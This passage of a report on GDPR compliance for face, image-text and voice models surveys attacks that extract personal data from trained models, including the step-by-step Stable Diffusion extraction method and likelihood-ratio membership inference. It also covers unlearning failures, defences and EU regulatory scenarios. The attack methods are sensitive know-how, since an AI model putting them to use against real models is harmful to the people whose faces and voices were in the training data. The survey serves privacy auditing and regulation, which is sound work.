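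Even a success rate of 28% is far from insignificant. The recovered likeness also depends on the person's own data, since a model trained without that person would have no label for them. A face classifier that still has an output for each named person is therefore very unlikely to count as anonymous. But the developer in case A usually discards the output layer and keeps a network that only produces embeddings. That network has no score for "this actor" that an attacker could maximise, so these success rates do not carry over to it.

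### Turning templates back into faces

An attacker who has a person's template can still use an embedding network to rebuild that person's face. *LBFTI* (2026) assumes that the attacker has obtained a template, for example from a leaked database, and can send their own photographs to the recognition system. The attacker collects many pairs of photographs and templates, then trains a second network to turn templates into faces. The reconstructed face should pass the system's identity check, pass the check of a system the attacker has never used, and look like the right person to a human. *GMoE-FTI* (2026) aims to train one such network for several types of template.

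An attacker who has the parameters doesn't need to train anything. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) describes a method that starts with a pool of 1,000 generated faces and picks the three whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. It then adjusts these until the similarity reaches 0.99, for at most 100 steps.

These attacks confirm that a gallery is personal data, because a template can serve as a rough substitute for a photograph. They provide little evidence about whether the network contains its training data, because they reconstruct the face from the template and also work on people who were never in the training set. The reference lists that ArcFace keeps during training are an exception, because an attacker who finds them in a published file could probably rebuild the training faces in the same way.

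### Copies of photographs in image generators

The best-known extraction experiment is by Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, usually guided by a text prompt. The main target was Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available model trained on 160 million images. The attack needed only black-box access, but the researchers knew the captions in the training set:

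1. They looked for pictures that appeared many times in the training set and took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated ones.
2. They generated 500 pictures from each caption, or 175 million in total.
3. They looked for captions where at least ten of the 500 pictures were nearly identical. Different random noise normally gives different pictures, so repeated near-copies suggest a memorised image.
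4. They compared these pictures with the training images pixel by pixel.

Researchers found 94 generated pictures close enough to a training image to meet their definition of extraction, and another 13 that looked like near-copies to the human eye. Together, that is about one for every 3,300 captions. In 58% of the extracted pictures, the main subject was a recognisable person. For example, the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American author, produced an almost exact copy of her Wikipedia profile picture.

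One in 3,300 is probably too high an estimate of the risk for most people in the training set, because the researchers chose the most duplicated pictures. It could be too low for somebody with an unusual picture, because the search was not designed to find those. Under the EDPB's test, whether any copies exist matters more than the average risk.

The rate also varies between models. Google's Imagen, a larger model that its developer had not released, reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images. The researchers then tried the 500 most unusual images in Imagen's training set and recovered three. Each appeared there only once, so removing duplicates would not have protected everybody. The same approach recovered none of the 10,000 most unusual images from Stable Diffusion.

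### Likenesses that are not copies

Nasr and colleagues deliberately used a narrow definition of extraction. When they asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, they did not count the recognisable portrait it produced because it matched no training image. This definition is too narrow for data protection, because the GDPR covers information about a person, not only copies of files.

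*NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely four image models reproduce the likenesses of real people. It used the names and photographs of 1,269 people with English Wikipedia pages, from the very famous to the fairly obscure. Each model generated four pictures of each person, and a face-recognition network compared them with the real photograph. All four models produced closer likenesses of more famous people, with correlations between fame and likeness of 0.36 to 0.53.

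The researchers also developed a test that needs no photograph of the person. It relies on a model's tendency to draw the same face repeatedly for a name it has learned, but different faces for an unfamiliar name. They paired each real name with a similar-looking invented one, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. On one version of Stable Diffusion XL, the test distinguished real names from invented ones with 90% accuracy for the more famous half of the list. For the least famous tenth, it did about as well as guessing on all four models.

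This is good evidence that image models contain personal data about celebrities, but weaker evidence that they contain none about everybody else, because the researchers did not test private individuals. Even the least famous people on the list have a Wikipedia page. A private person whose picture went viral could be more exposed than a minor politician.

Less is known about exact copies in newer models. *Finding DoRI* (2025) notes that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was the only model with a comprehensive public list of memorised prompts, so researchers could not run comparable studies on others. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) tested the later Stable Diffusion 3.5, which no longer fully reproduced one picture that the older model had copied. Researchers could still match the distorted result to its source, partly because it kept a person in a specific pose,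 so a model that fails to copy an image in full may still retain some of it.

### Text and speech

In 2024 the Hamburg authority raised the point that a model can produce a true statement about someone by coincidence. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test for this in language models, by running the same attack on texts from the training set and on similar texts the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia entries written after training ended. A result counts as memorisation only if it is stronger than the results on the unseen texts.

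Comparing a model's output on training passages with its output on unseen ones makes a large difference for short passages. The language model OLMo 2 correctly continued about 7.5% of Wikipedia passages from its training set for ten tokens, but it also did this for about 1.8% of passages it had never seen, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were false positives. In another test, researchers found a prompt that made a model produce a famous quotation by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found one that made it produce a remark by a basketball player from 2026, long after the model's training.

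Coincidence is therefore a real problem, as Hamburg argued, but Hamburg was wrong to conclude that nobody can rule it out. Even a short string can be hard to predict. If a model completes a woman's telephone number correctly but fails on similar numbers that were not in its training data, the correct answer is probably not a coincidence.

Cooper and colleagues also distinguish memorisation from extraction. They found that a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ of generating a 50-token passage from a book could be enough to show that Llama 3.1, a large open model, had memorised it. But somebody would have to prompt the model about 10²⁷ times to see such a passage, and would need the original text to recognise it. Such a model holds information that nobody is reasonably likely to obtain by prompting, so a failed extraction does not show that the model has memorised nothing.

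Developers also run such tests. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found that Gemma 3 models memorised long passages much less often than earlier models, and that the memorised outputs contained no personal information. An authority would want this sort of evidence, but a sample of outputs cannot cover everybody in the training data.

*Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, cites research in which speech tokens, the units into which speech models divide sound, leaked information about the speaker's identity even when the transcript looked harmless. As with the attacks on face templates, the information came from a recording that somebody put into a system, not from the training data.

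An experiment on image models is a closer comparison for case C (the voice clone). In *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024), researchers extracted training images from models that users had fine-tuned on a few pictures and posted online. They had the full parameters, so safeguards that work only when the model generates an image did not stop them. Voice clones are also fine-tuned on a few examples from one source, so the same risk seems plausible, although this experiment did not involve sound.

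### The likelihood ratio

Membership inference reveals less than the other attacks, and under the GDPR its success matters mainly when the training set is sensitive. It is still useful to developers, because an attacker who cannot tell whether a record was in the training data cannot confidently extract it from the model.

The standard method is the likelihood ratio attack, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced. It compares two explanations of the score that a model gives to a record:

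Λ = p(score | record was in training) / p(score | record was not in training)

To estimate the two probabilities, the attacker trains many "shadow" models that resemble the target, half with the record and half without it. The attacker then fits a bell curve to each half's scores and compares the target's score with both curves. Suppose the scores average 4 with the record and 2 without it, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the target scores 4. The ratio of the two probabilities is then e², or about 7.4.

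The probability that a candidate was in the training set depends on how likely membership was beforehand, as well as on the test result. If only 1% of the candidates were in the training set, a likelihood ratio of 7.4 raises that probability to about 7%.

The reliability of a membership test's positive results depends on how many of the candidates were in the training set, as well as on the test's error rates. Suppose a test flags 10% of the photographs that were in the training set and 0.1% of those that were not. If an investigator runs it on 100,000 photographs, of which 1,000 were in the training set, it correctly flags 100 and wrongly flags 99, so only about half of the flagged photographs were in the training set. If half of the 100,000 had been in the training set, about 99% of the flags would have been correct.

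Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should judge membership inference attacks by how many members (records used in training) they catch at a very low false alarm rate. A simple older attack was right 60% of the time on average, but caught no members at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. With 256 shadow models, the likelihood ratio attack caught 8.4% of members at that rate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. It caught 27.6% on the similar CIFAR-100 and 1.4% on a set of Wikipedia text, but none of these figures is for a face dataset.

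Diffusion models leak more. On CIFAR-10, an improved version of the attack by Nasr and colleagues identified 44% of the training images at the same false alarm rate, and better models were easier to attack. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the attack's success is closely related to how much larger a model's error is on new data than on its training data. Developers can measure this gap as a warning sign without running an attack.

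### Why a membership test is weak proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that people cannot use membership inference tests to prove that a large commercial model was trained on their photographs. To show that a false accusation is unlikely, a person would need to know how the same model would behave if the developer had left out their data. Outsiders do not know the rest of the training set or the exact training method, and could not afford to repeat the training even if they did.

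They also reject the usual substitute, measuring false alarms on material from after the training date. Newer material differs in other ways, such as the events it describes, so a test may only be distinguishing old texts from new ones. This problem also affects Cooper and colleagues, who use such comparisons and accept that the guarantee depends on how well the older and newer texts match. Both papers treat a long, near-exact reproduction as strong evidence, so their disagreement matters most for borderline scores.

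Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often mistake a close neighbour of a training record for the record itself. A company could use this weakness in court to discredit an auditor. It matters less in data protection than in copyright, because if the test confuses two photographs of the same woman, the company has still trained on her data. It matters more if the neighbour is a photograph of a different woman who looks like her.

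Zhang and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that would show a model was trained on particular data: extracting a substantial part of the data, adding a watermark before publication, or adding a random "canary". For example, a publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article. If the model wasn't trained on the article, the chance that the real number ranks among the best k of N possible numbers is at most k/N, or one in a million for the best 1,000 of a billion. A photographer could do the same with captions, but only before publishing them, and a model might not learn a number that appears only once in its training data.

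These limits affect complainants more than regulators, because a regulator can leave it to the developer to prove its claim, and the developer can run better tests than an outsider can.

### Real people in synthetic face datasets

Leaks also matter for the necessity test, where synthetic faces are the main alternative to scraped photographs. In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) examined six synthetic datasets. They used a face-recognition network to compare every synthetic face with every real face in the generator's training data, then checked the 1,500 most similar pairs by eye. All six datasets contained faces that several observers agreed showed real people from the training photographs. DCFace leaked even though its makers had already removed faces too similar to real ones.

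At the network's usual threshold, almost every synthetic face matched a real person, but many of those matches did not convince a human. The paper therefore gives no leakage rate.

Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) explain in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* why the usual measure of leakage fails. At a false match rate of 0.1%, every synthetic face in nine datasets matched somebody in CASIA-WebFace, including faces from generators built without that dataset. Chance would predict this, since at that rate any face should match about 500 of CASIA-WebFace's 494,000 photographs.

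In their alternative, they find the most similar real person for each synthetic person, and the most similar other real person for each real person. They then pair synthetic and real people at random and calculate the percentage of pairs in which the synthetic person has the closer match. A value of 50 means synthetic people are no closer to real people than real people are to one another, and higher values indicate leakage.

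Three of the nine datasets scored above 50: CemiFace (93.3), SFace2 (68.5) and IDNet (57.1). CemiFace included five copies of real photographs among the 55 pictures of each supposedly invented person. Without those copies it still scored about 89, because its makers had used real people's embeddings to steer the generator.

IDiff-Face, the 500,000-image dataset that is a strong argument against small scraped collections, scored 38.8 on the newer measure against its generator's training photographs. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel also found individual leaked faces in IDiff-Face, which the score does not rule out because the measure describes a whole dataset and can miss a few copies. IDiff-Face still looks much less intrusive than half a million scraped photographs, but its users cannot assume it contains no personal data. Developers who use it should search it for close matches to the training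 photographs and remove them.

### Removing duplicates

The simplest defence is to remove duplicate images before training. Nasr and colleagues found that most of the images they extracted had at least 100 near-copies in the training set, although their search had targeted duplicated images. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained on a deduplicated dataset, and *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports that exact copies are much rarer in models trained this way. Partial copies, such as the same layout with different details, still occur.

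Deduplication removes only copies of the same photograph. It would stop a model from reproducing a repeated portrait of a singer, but the model could still learn the singer's face from a thousand other pictures. It helps even less in case A, because a face-recognition network needs many different photographs of each person.

### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy is the only common defence that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The formula given earlier, with ε alone, is its strictest form. Developers usually train with a looser version that adds a second number, δ:

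Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the training method, D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, and δ, often 0.00001 or less, is a small allowance for cases where the stricter guarantee fails. In each training step, the developer limits how much any one example can change the parameters, then adds the noise.

ε-differential privacy directly limits membership inference, which tests whether a record was in the training data. The share of training records that a test correctly identifies can be at most e^ε times its false alarm rate. With ε = 1 and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, no test can identify more than about 0.27% of them. With ε = 8 and the same false alarm rate, this limit is above 100% and so has no effect, even if actual attacks still fail.

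If the guarantee covers only single photographs, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε) for somebody with k photographs in the set. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 20 for somebody with 30 photographs and almost 500 million for somebody with 200.

The main obstacle to using differential privacy for faces is the loss of accuracy. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found it hard to train a useful face-recognition network with differential privacy, so they tested the defence on handwritten digits instead. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues concluded that existing privacy techniques did not offer an acceptable trade-off for diffusion models either. Both results are too old to settle what is possible now, but part of the difficulty comes from the task, because the added noise has to hide what any one person contributes, while a recognition network learns from what makes each person different.

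The noise harms the model less when the dataset includes more people, because each person then contributes a smaller share of what the network learns. A developer could therefore protect individuals better by collecting data about more of them, which creates an awkward incentive.

Zhang and colleagues also found that differential privacy did little to stop model inversion, even at ε = 0.1. Their attack reconstructed what a typical "7" looks like, a general pattern that the model learned from thousands of examples and that differential privacy is not meant to hide. A model learns a particular person's face, however, only from that person's photographs. A guarantee that protects all of a person's photographs together should limit how much the model reveals about their face, but the digit experiment did not test that.

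### What this means for cases A, B and C

In case A, there is strong evidence that personal data can be recovered from a published classifier with named outputs, or from a file that still contains ArcFace's reference lists. The experiments above don't settle whether this is also true of a network that only produces embeddings. The inversion attacks need outputs that such a network no longer has, and the membership figures come from tests on animals, vehicles and text. The developer could investigate this by training several smaller networks, with and without some of the celebrities, and checking whether the networks treat new photographs of those people differently. A clear difference would show that the parameters reveal who was in the training set, though not what they look like.

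In case B (the image-and-text model), the results of Alper and colleagues make a claim of anonymity very hard to defend unless the developer removed names and blurred faces before training. Even then, the developer needs to check that this worked by prompting the model with the captions of its most duplicated and most unusual training pictures, and with a sample of private people's names that were in the data before filtering.

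In case C, the clone reproduces the speaker's voice by design, so the experiments are relevant mainly to the recordings, which may include private remarks or other people talking in the background. Researchers have extracted training pictures from fine-tuned image models, which suggests that deleting the recordings may not be enough if the developer publishes the tuned model.

The developer could test the base model by giving it short clips of speakers from the training set and of similar speakers who were not in it, then comparing how closely it imitates each group. If it imitates the training speakers much better, it has retained information about their voices.

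## What follows for building, sharing and using foundation models

If a trained model still contains personal data, everyone who stores or runs it needs a legal basis under the GDPR, including companies that did not take part in the training. If the training was also unlawful, regulators have to decide whether the model can stay in use. The EDPB's 2024 opinion addresses this with three scenarios. They cover only training that lacked a valid legal basis, so breaches of other duties, such as informing people, may have further consequences.

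### The developer uses its own unlawfully trained model

In the first scenario, a company trains a model unlawfully, the model retains personal data, and the same company then uses the model. For example, the developer in case B (the image-and-text model) ignores robots.txt, fails the balancing test, and then sells access to the model.

The Board does not treat that service as automatically unlawful. The authority first has to decide whether development and deployment have separate purposes, and then how far the missing legal basis for the training affects the later use. If the company relies on legitimate interest for the service too, it has to assess the deployment separately. The unlawful training counts against it in that balancing test, partly because people may not expect such a use. If an authority orders the company to erase the unlawfully processed data, it cannot go on using them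 in the model.

National law can be stricter. Italy's data protection code, which the Board mentions in a footnote, bars anyone from using data processed in breach of the rules.

### Another company uses the model

In the second scenario, the model retains personal data and a different company deploys it. The authority then examines the developer and the deployer separately, and the deployer must show that it appropriately assessed whether the training was lawful. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, warns its clients that deployers who skip this assessment can face enforcement themselves.

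The EDPB expects the deployer to check where the training data came from, including whether they came from a data breach, and whether a regulator or court has ruled against the developer. The greater the risk to the people in the training data, the more detailed authorities may expect this check to be. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must declare that their systems comply with data protection law, but the EDPB does not treat this declaration as conclusive.

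A deployer could reasonably start with these checks:

- Sources: read the summary of training content that the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish, and ask about anything it leaves vague.
- Rulings: search for decisions against the developer or the suppliers of its datasets.
- Anonymity: if the developer claims that the model is anonymous, ask for the results of its attack tests.
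- Safeguards: find out which filters the developer has built in and whether customers can switch them off. Under the opinion, filters that a deployer cannot get around count in the balancing test.
- Requests: agree who answers people who want their data removed, and how quickly the developer sends out corrected versions.

Searching for rulings against a model is the weak part of a deployer's checks, because regulators have decided very few cases about AI models. A clean record may only mean that nobody has investigated. The Board says that a deployer "could not ignore" unlawful training once an authority has established it. This could tempt deployers to ask few questions before then. An authority should therefore give little credit to a deployer that checked for rulings but never asked where the faces or voices came from.

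### Unlawful training followed by anonymisation

In the third scenario, the developer trains the model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anybody uses it. If the developer can prove anonymity under the test described earlier, the Board considers that the GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the unlawful training should not affect that use. The GDPR still covers any new personal data that users feed in, such as a photograph they want described, but the original breach does not make this new processing unlawful. The authority has to check the developer's proof of anonymity, and a deployer should ask for the same evidence, because if the claim is wrong, the deployer is using a model that contains unlawfully processed data.

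This scenario may let a developer keep what it gained by breaking the law. Suppose the developer in case A (the face-recognition model) scrapes ten million named portraits without an Article 9 exception, trains a network, deletes the portraits, and shows that nobody can recover anyone's data from the parameters. It now has a commercial product that it could not have built lawfully, and its customers have no reason to worry about the training. A competitor that paid volunteers for their photographs would have spent more and probably ended up with a less accurate network.

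According to the Board, authorities can still act against the training, and against the anonymisation, which is itself processing of personal data. They can impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But a successful model may be worth more than that, and the Clearview cases show that a company abroad may never pay the fine.

The opinion also leaves it unclear whether an authority could order the developer to delete the anonymous model. The measures it lists for unlawful training include erasing the model, but the GDPR's power to order erasure concerns personal data, and the developer would argue that the model contains none. An authority might instead use its power to order a controller to bring its processing into line with the law, but it is doubtful whether that power covers a model that no longer involves personal data.

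The Board's position is defensible. The GDPR protects people by regulating the use of their personal data, and reading a statistical report isn't unlawful just because the survey behind it broke the rules. The scenario also gives developers a reason to remove personal data from their models. But the Board could have kept that incentive and still denied the benefit to developers who knew their training was unlawful.

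Much will depend on how strictly authorities check the claims. Matheson's *EDPB publishes CEF report on the right to erasure*, a law firm's summary of a joint review by European authorities, reports that some companies responded to erasure requests by anonymising the data ineffectively instead of deleting it. A developer with a valuable model at stake has a much stronger motive to do the same.

### Access through an interface and published parameters

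A company that uses a model only through an interface never holds the parameters, so its duties mainly concern the prompts it sends and the answers it receives. If a problem appears, the provider can add a filter or replace the model for all its customers at once.

A company that downloads a model's parameters also stores any personal data they contain. If they do contain personal data, the GDPR's duties apply to everyone who handles the model, including distributors and deployers, according to CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). Each must have a legal basis, inform people, respect their rights and keep the model secure.

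CNIL also accepts that a company can build a system around a non-anonymous model so that using the system falls outside the GDPR. Users must be unable to reach or copy the model, the safeguards must be robust, and the provider must always test the system by attacking it. This could work for the developer in case B if it only sells access, but not for published parameters, which anyone can run without the safeguards.

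*Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of correction and erasure in AI supply chains, explains that a developer's duties after a successful erasure request depend on how it has shared its model. A developer that only offers access has to update one copy. If it has given the model to known customers, it must tell them about the request unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and CNIL expects it to send them an updated version. If it has published the model, it need only take reasonable steps to inform others who use it. That is close to impossible for a model like Meta's Llama, which people have downloaded more than a billion times.

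CNIL's *Open source AI project* describes how personal data can pass from a published model to one built from it, and then to a third. The regulator has built a tool called Genmod that traces which models were built from which, using public records on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. According to CNIL's *AI* (2026), an unlimited search now takes about 20 seconds and the records can update weekly. The tool helps a regulator find public copies of a model that has memorised somebody's data, but it cannot find copies on private servers or delete any copies.

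None of this makes open release unlawful. CNIL's *The legal basis of legitimate interests* (2024) counts openness as a benefit in the legitimate interest test if the developer adds safeguards, but warns that publishing the training data can itself put people at risk. According to LexBlog, these safeguards include transparency, restrictive licences, security measures and effective ways to exercise rights, though a licence does little to stop someone who ignores it. Since a developer cannot recall published parameters, it should do its most demanding tests before release, and it could first offer the model through an interface for some months to see what users manage to extract.

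### Rights once training is over

People have rights over their personal data in the training dataset and, if the model is not anonymous, in the model too. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) advises developers answering a request to say which of the two the answer covers, because correcting a dataset does not change a model already trained on it.

**Access.** People can ask for a copy of their data in the dataset, including any labels, and for whatever the developer knows about the source. The developer does not have to keep names or faces just to answer such requests, but people can help it find their data by supplying a photograph, a username or a web address. In case B, an index of web addresses would let the developer find the picture somebody complains about without running face recognition on everyone else.

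People's right of access is harder to apply to data in the model itself. CNIL suggests that developers ask people for the prompts that seem to reveal their data, or test the model with prepared prompts, and then send those people examples of the output. If the tests find nothing but cannot rule out memorisation, the developer should tell the person that. CNIL accepts that a developer generally cannot find everything its model has retained about one person. Graßhoff and colleagues call this a potential "dangerous loophole", since a developer could answer every request by saying that it cannot identify anybody.

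**Correction.** In a dataset, correction may mean moving a portrait that the developer in case A has filed under the wrong name. In a model, the usual problem is a false statement, such as a chatbot's claim that an innocent man committed a crime. The developer has to take account of the harm this causes, even if the claim was not in the training data.

**Erasure and objection.** Removing a picture from a dataset is usually simple. For requests that concern the model itself, CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk of disclosure against the cost of a remedy. In one of its examples, a public figure asks a developer to erase them from a language model that correctly describes their public role. The developer may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. In another, a model for insurers reveals how much a claimant received in a settlement, and the developer must in principle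 find a solution.

The first example would be less convincing for case B, because an image model that has learned a politician's face can produce deepfakes, which harm people far more than an accurate job description does. Some lawyers also deny that cost can excuse the developer. Graßhoff and colleagues quote Juliussen, Rui and Johansen, who argue that people can demand full retraining because it is the only method with a proven guarantee.

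A developer normally has one month to answer a request and can extend this by two months if the case is complex. CNIL suggests collecting requests and retraining periodically, with filters in the meantime. Neither is needed for people who object before training starts.

### Filters, retraining and unlearning

Output filters are the cheapest remedy. CNIL prefers general rules, such as detecting and replacing personal details in any answer, to a blacklist of people who have complained. A blacklist is a sensitive file, and a model that suddenly refuses to discuss someone may reveal that their data were in the training set. Filters leave the model's parameters unchanged, so CNIL accepts them only if the developer shows that users cannot get around them.

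Retraining without the person's data is the most effective remedy, but the developer needs to have kept the rest of the dataset. Retraining a large foundation model for each request also costs far too much.

Machine unlearning aims for a similar result with less computation. Exact methods guarantee a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the deleted data. One design divides the training set into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers, so a deletion requires retraining only one of the 20. Each model learns from less data, which usually reduces accuracy, and the design does not suit a single very large network.

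Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead. A simple form of unlearning reverses the usual training step for the examples to be forgotten, adding η·∂L/∂w to each parameter instead of subtracting it. Ordinary training continues on other data so that the model remains useful. This takes much less computation, but traces of the data can remain, and Graßhoff and colleagues found no standard way to check. Performance can also collapse as the developer removes more data, and it may fall more for some groups than others. If many people from a small ethnic group asked the developer in case A to unlearn their faces, the network might make more mistakes with the rest of that group.

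Researchers have recovered data that models had supposedly forgotten, in at least three ways:

- Comparing versions: an attacker who has the model from before and after a deletion can look for what changed. Graßhoff and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which attackers reconstructed deleted records with high confidence. Its strongest results were for simple linear models, where the change in the parameters points almost directly to the missing record. Even exact deletion does not prevent this.
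- Rounding the parameters: many people store downloaded models at lower precision so that they fit on ordinary computers. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) tested language models that had unlearned news articles and books. With methods designed to preserve general performance, the models retained 21% of the forgotten knowledge on average, and 83% after the researchers rounded the parameters to 4 bits. Unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding undid most of it.
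- Further training: in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo leading unlearning methods. Those methods had targeted hazardous knowledge, not personal data.

The two 2025 experiments used text, so faces and voices might behave differently. But all three attacks need more than ordinary access, which an attacker gets when a model's parameters are published. Publishing a corrected version can even increase the risk, because anyone who kept the old file can compare the two.

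These results are consistent with the EDPB's July 2026 draft, in which the Board admits that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. The Board would accept unlearning as an alternative to filters or retraining if future methods could guarantee deletion, but such methods still seem some way off for large models.

### Can a regulator order a company to delete a model?

Article 58 of the GDPR lets authorities fine companies, ban their processing, order them to erase data, and order them to bring their processing into line with the law. Authorities can order erasure even if nobody has complained. For an unlawfully trained model, the EDPB's first remedy is to erase the part of the dataset that the developer processed unlawfully. If that is impossible, an authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both.

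Any such order has to be proportionate. Authorities can consider the risk to individuals, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. If the developer can retrain the model without the unlawful data, deleting the model may be disproportionate. CNIL says it may require a company to retrain or remove a model after a serious leak.

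No European data protection authority appears to have ordered a company to delete a trained model, although authorities do not publish every decision. The Clearview orders covered photographs and templates but not the neural network. Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report*, a law firm's summary, says that X agreed to delete the datasets of European posts it had collected to train Grok, but does not mention deleting any model. The Irish Data Protection Commission's formal inquiry into X, which its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists among the year's main events, could be the first real test of whether an authority will order a model deleted.

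Ireland's Data Protection Commission prefers to intervene before training. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary system in which companies discuss new products with the regulator before launch. On 4 December 2026, the regulator gave an example of what this can achieve. Several technology companies that had planned to train models on private messages their AI agents could read have now committed not to (*DPC statement on AI agents*, 2026).

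This approach makes sense when nobody can reliably remove data afterwards. Its weaknesses are that the public sees only the outcome and that a commitment is easier to drop than an order. The regulator has said it will take further action if necessary.

### The Everalbum order

The United States has gone further in at least one face-recognition case. Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app, and in 2017 added a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them. It also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face-recognition software, which it sold to businesses.

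The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, accused Everalbum of misleading users about when it applied face recognition and of keeping photographs after promising to delete them when users deactivated their accounts. A settlement that became final in May 2021 required Everalbum to delete the photographs from deactivated accounts, the face embeddings of users who had not expressly consented, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photographs.

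It was enough for the FTC that the company had built the models with photographs it had obtained or used deceptively, whether or not the models contained personal data. Under the EDPB's third scenario, a European developer in the same position could try to keep its model by proving that the model is anonymous.

The American approach has limits too. Everalbum agreed to the order, so no court ruled on whether the FTC could have imposed it. The case also depended on broken promises to the company's own users. The developer in case A has promised nothing to the people whose pictures it scrapes, so the same argument would be harder to make against it. In Europe, the law clearly covers scraping, but regulators' power over the resulting model is uncertain.

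### Duties in the three cases

The table lists the main duties of each company, assuming the developer has a valid legal basis for training. A distributor is a company that passes on someone else's model. If it only hosts the file on the developer's instructions, it may be a processor, which has fewer duties.

| Case | Developer | Distributor | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: face recognition | Find an Article 9 exception if training counts as identification; remove ArcFace's reference lists; test the network before deleting the photographs or publishing the parameters | Check where the photographs came from; ask for the attack tests; tell recipients about erasures | Find a legal basis and an Article 9 exception for its own gallery, even if the network is anonymous |
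| B: image-and-text model | Publish a summary of the training content; answer requests about both the dataset and the model; filter outputs; retrain periodically without the data of people whose requests succeed | Keep the documentation with the model; record who receives it where possible; pass on corrected versions | Check the sources and any rulings; keep the filters on; test for private people's names and faces; forward requests to the developer |
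| C: voice clone | Get the speaker's agreement, and explicit consent where Article 9 applies; treat the tuned model as personal data; delete it if the speaker validly withdraws | Confirm that the speaker agreed to the sharing; supply only named customers; tell them to stop if consent ends | Use the voice only as agreed; keep the model secure; delete its copy when the speaker's consent ends |

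## The proposal to write AI training into the GDPR

The GDPR does not mention artificial intelligence. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change that as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The amendments to the AI Act went through separately and have been in force since July 2026. Those to the GDPR are still only a proposal, and three of them bear directly on faces, voices and scraped data:

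- Article 88c lets a controller rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate an AI system or model.
- Article 9(2)(k) adds an exception to the ban on special-category data, for sensitive items that remain in training data or in a model despite the developer's precautions.
- Article 9(2)(l) adds an exception for biometric verification (checking that people are who they say they are) if the biometric data or the means of checking them are under the person's sole control.

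The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, settled on its version of the proposal on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament has not done so, and the two must agree on a common text before the GDPR can change.

### What Article 88c would add

Developers can already rely on legitimate interest to train a model, as the EDPB confirmed in 2024. Article 88c would write this into the GDPR. Under the Commission's version, developers would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* lists the safeguards developers would also have to demonstrate, including data minimisation, transparency and an unconditional right to object.

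The main addition in the Commission's version is a right to object without giving a reason. At present, people can object only on grounds relating to their particular situation, so a woman hiding from a violent former partner has to explain her circumstances to the developer. The new right would still do little once training is over, and ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* concludes that the proposed article "clarifies, but it does not transform". beck-live's *Digital Omnibus*, a German legal commentary, also predicts little practical benefit, because the outcome would still depend on the data, purpose and risks in each case.

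The running cases support this view. In case A (the face-recognition model), the main obstacles are Article 9 and the AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping, and Article 88c affects neither. In case B (the image-and-text model), the developer would no longer have to argue that building a general-purpose model is a legitimate interest, but the EDPB is already lenient about that. The developer would still have to show why it needs recognisable faces and names. In case C, a company that clones a voice from podcasts would find the first step of the test easier but could still fail the third, like the voice-generation company in the EDPB's example.

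### How the article disappeared and came back

In Joint Opinion 2/2026, adopted on 10 February, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data. Accounts of their position on Article 88c differ. The IAPP's slides, *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, report that they saw no need to add it, whereas Agence Europe (2026), a Brussels news service, reported that they favoured it if safeguards were put in place. These accounts are compatible, because the Board had already accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis for AI and so could consider the article unnecessary but still tolerate a version with safeguards.

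The governments were less tolerant, and a compromise text dated 15 April explicitly opposed Article 88c. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* proved premature in calling this definitive, though the Council kept its position for some months. The next compromise, Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), is dated 21 May. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that the surviving reforms had mostly moved into recitals and EDPB guidance. Recitals can influence how courts read an article but cannot create a legal basis.

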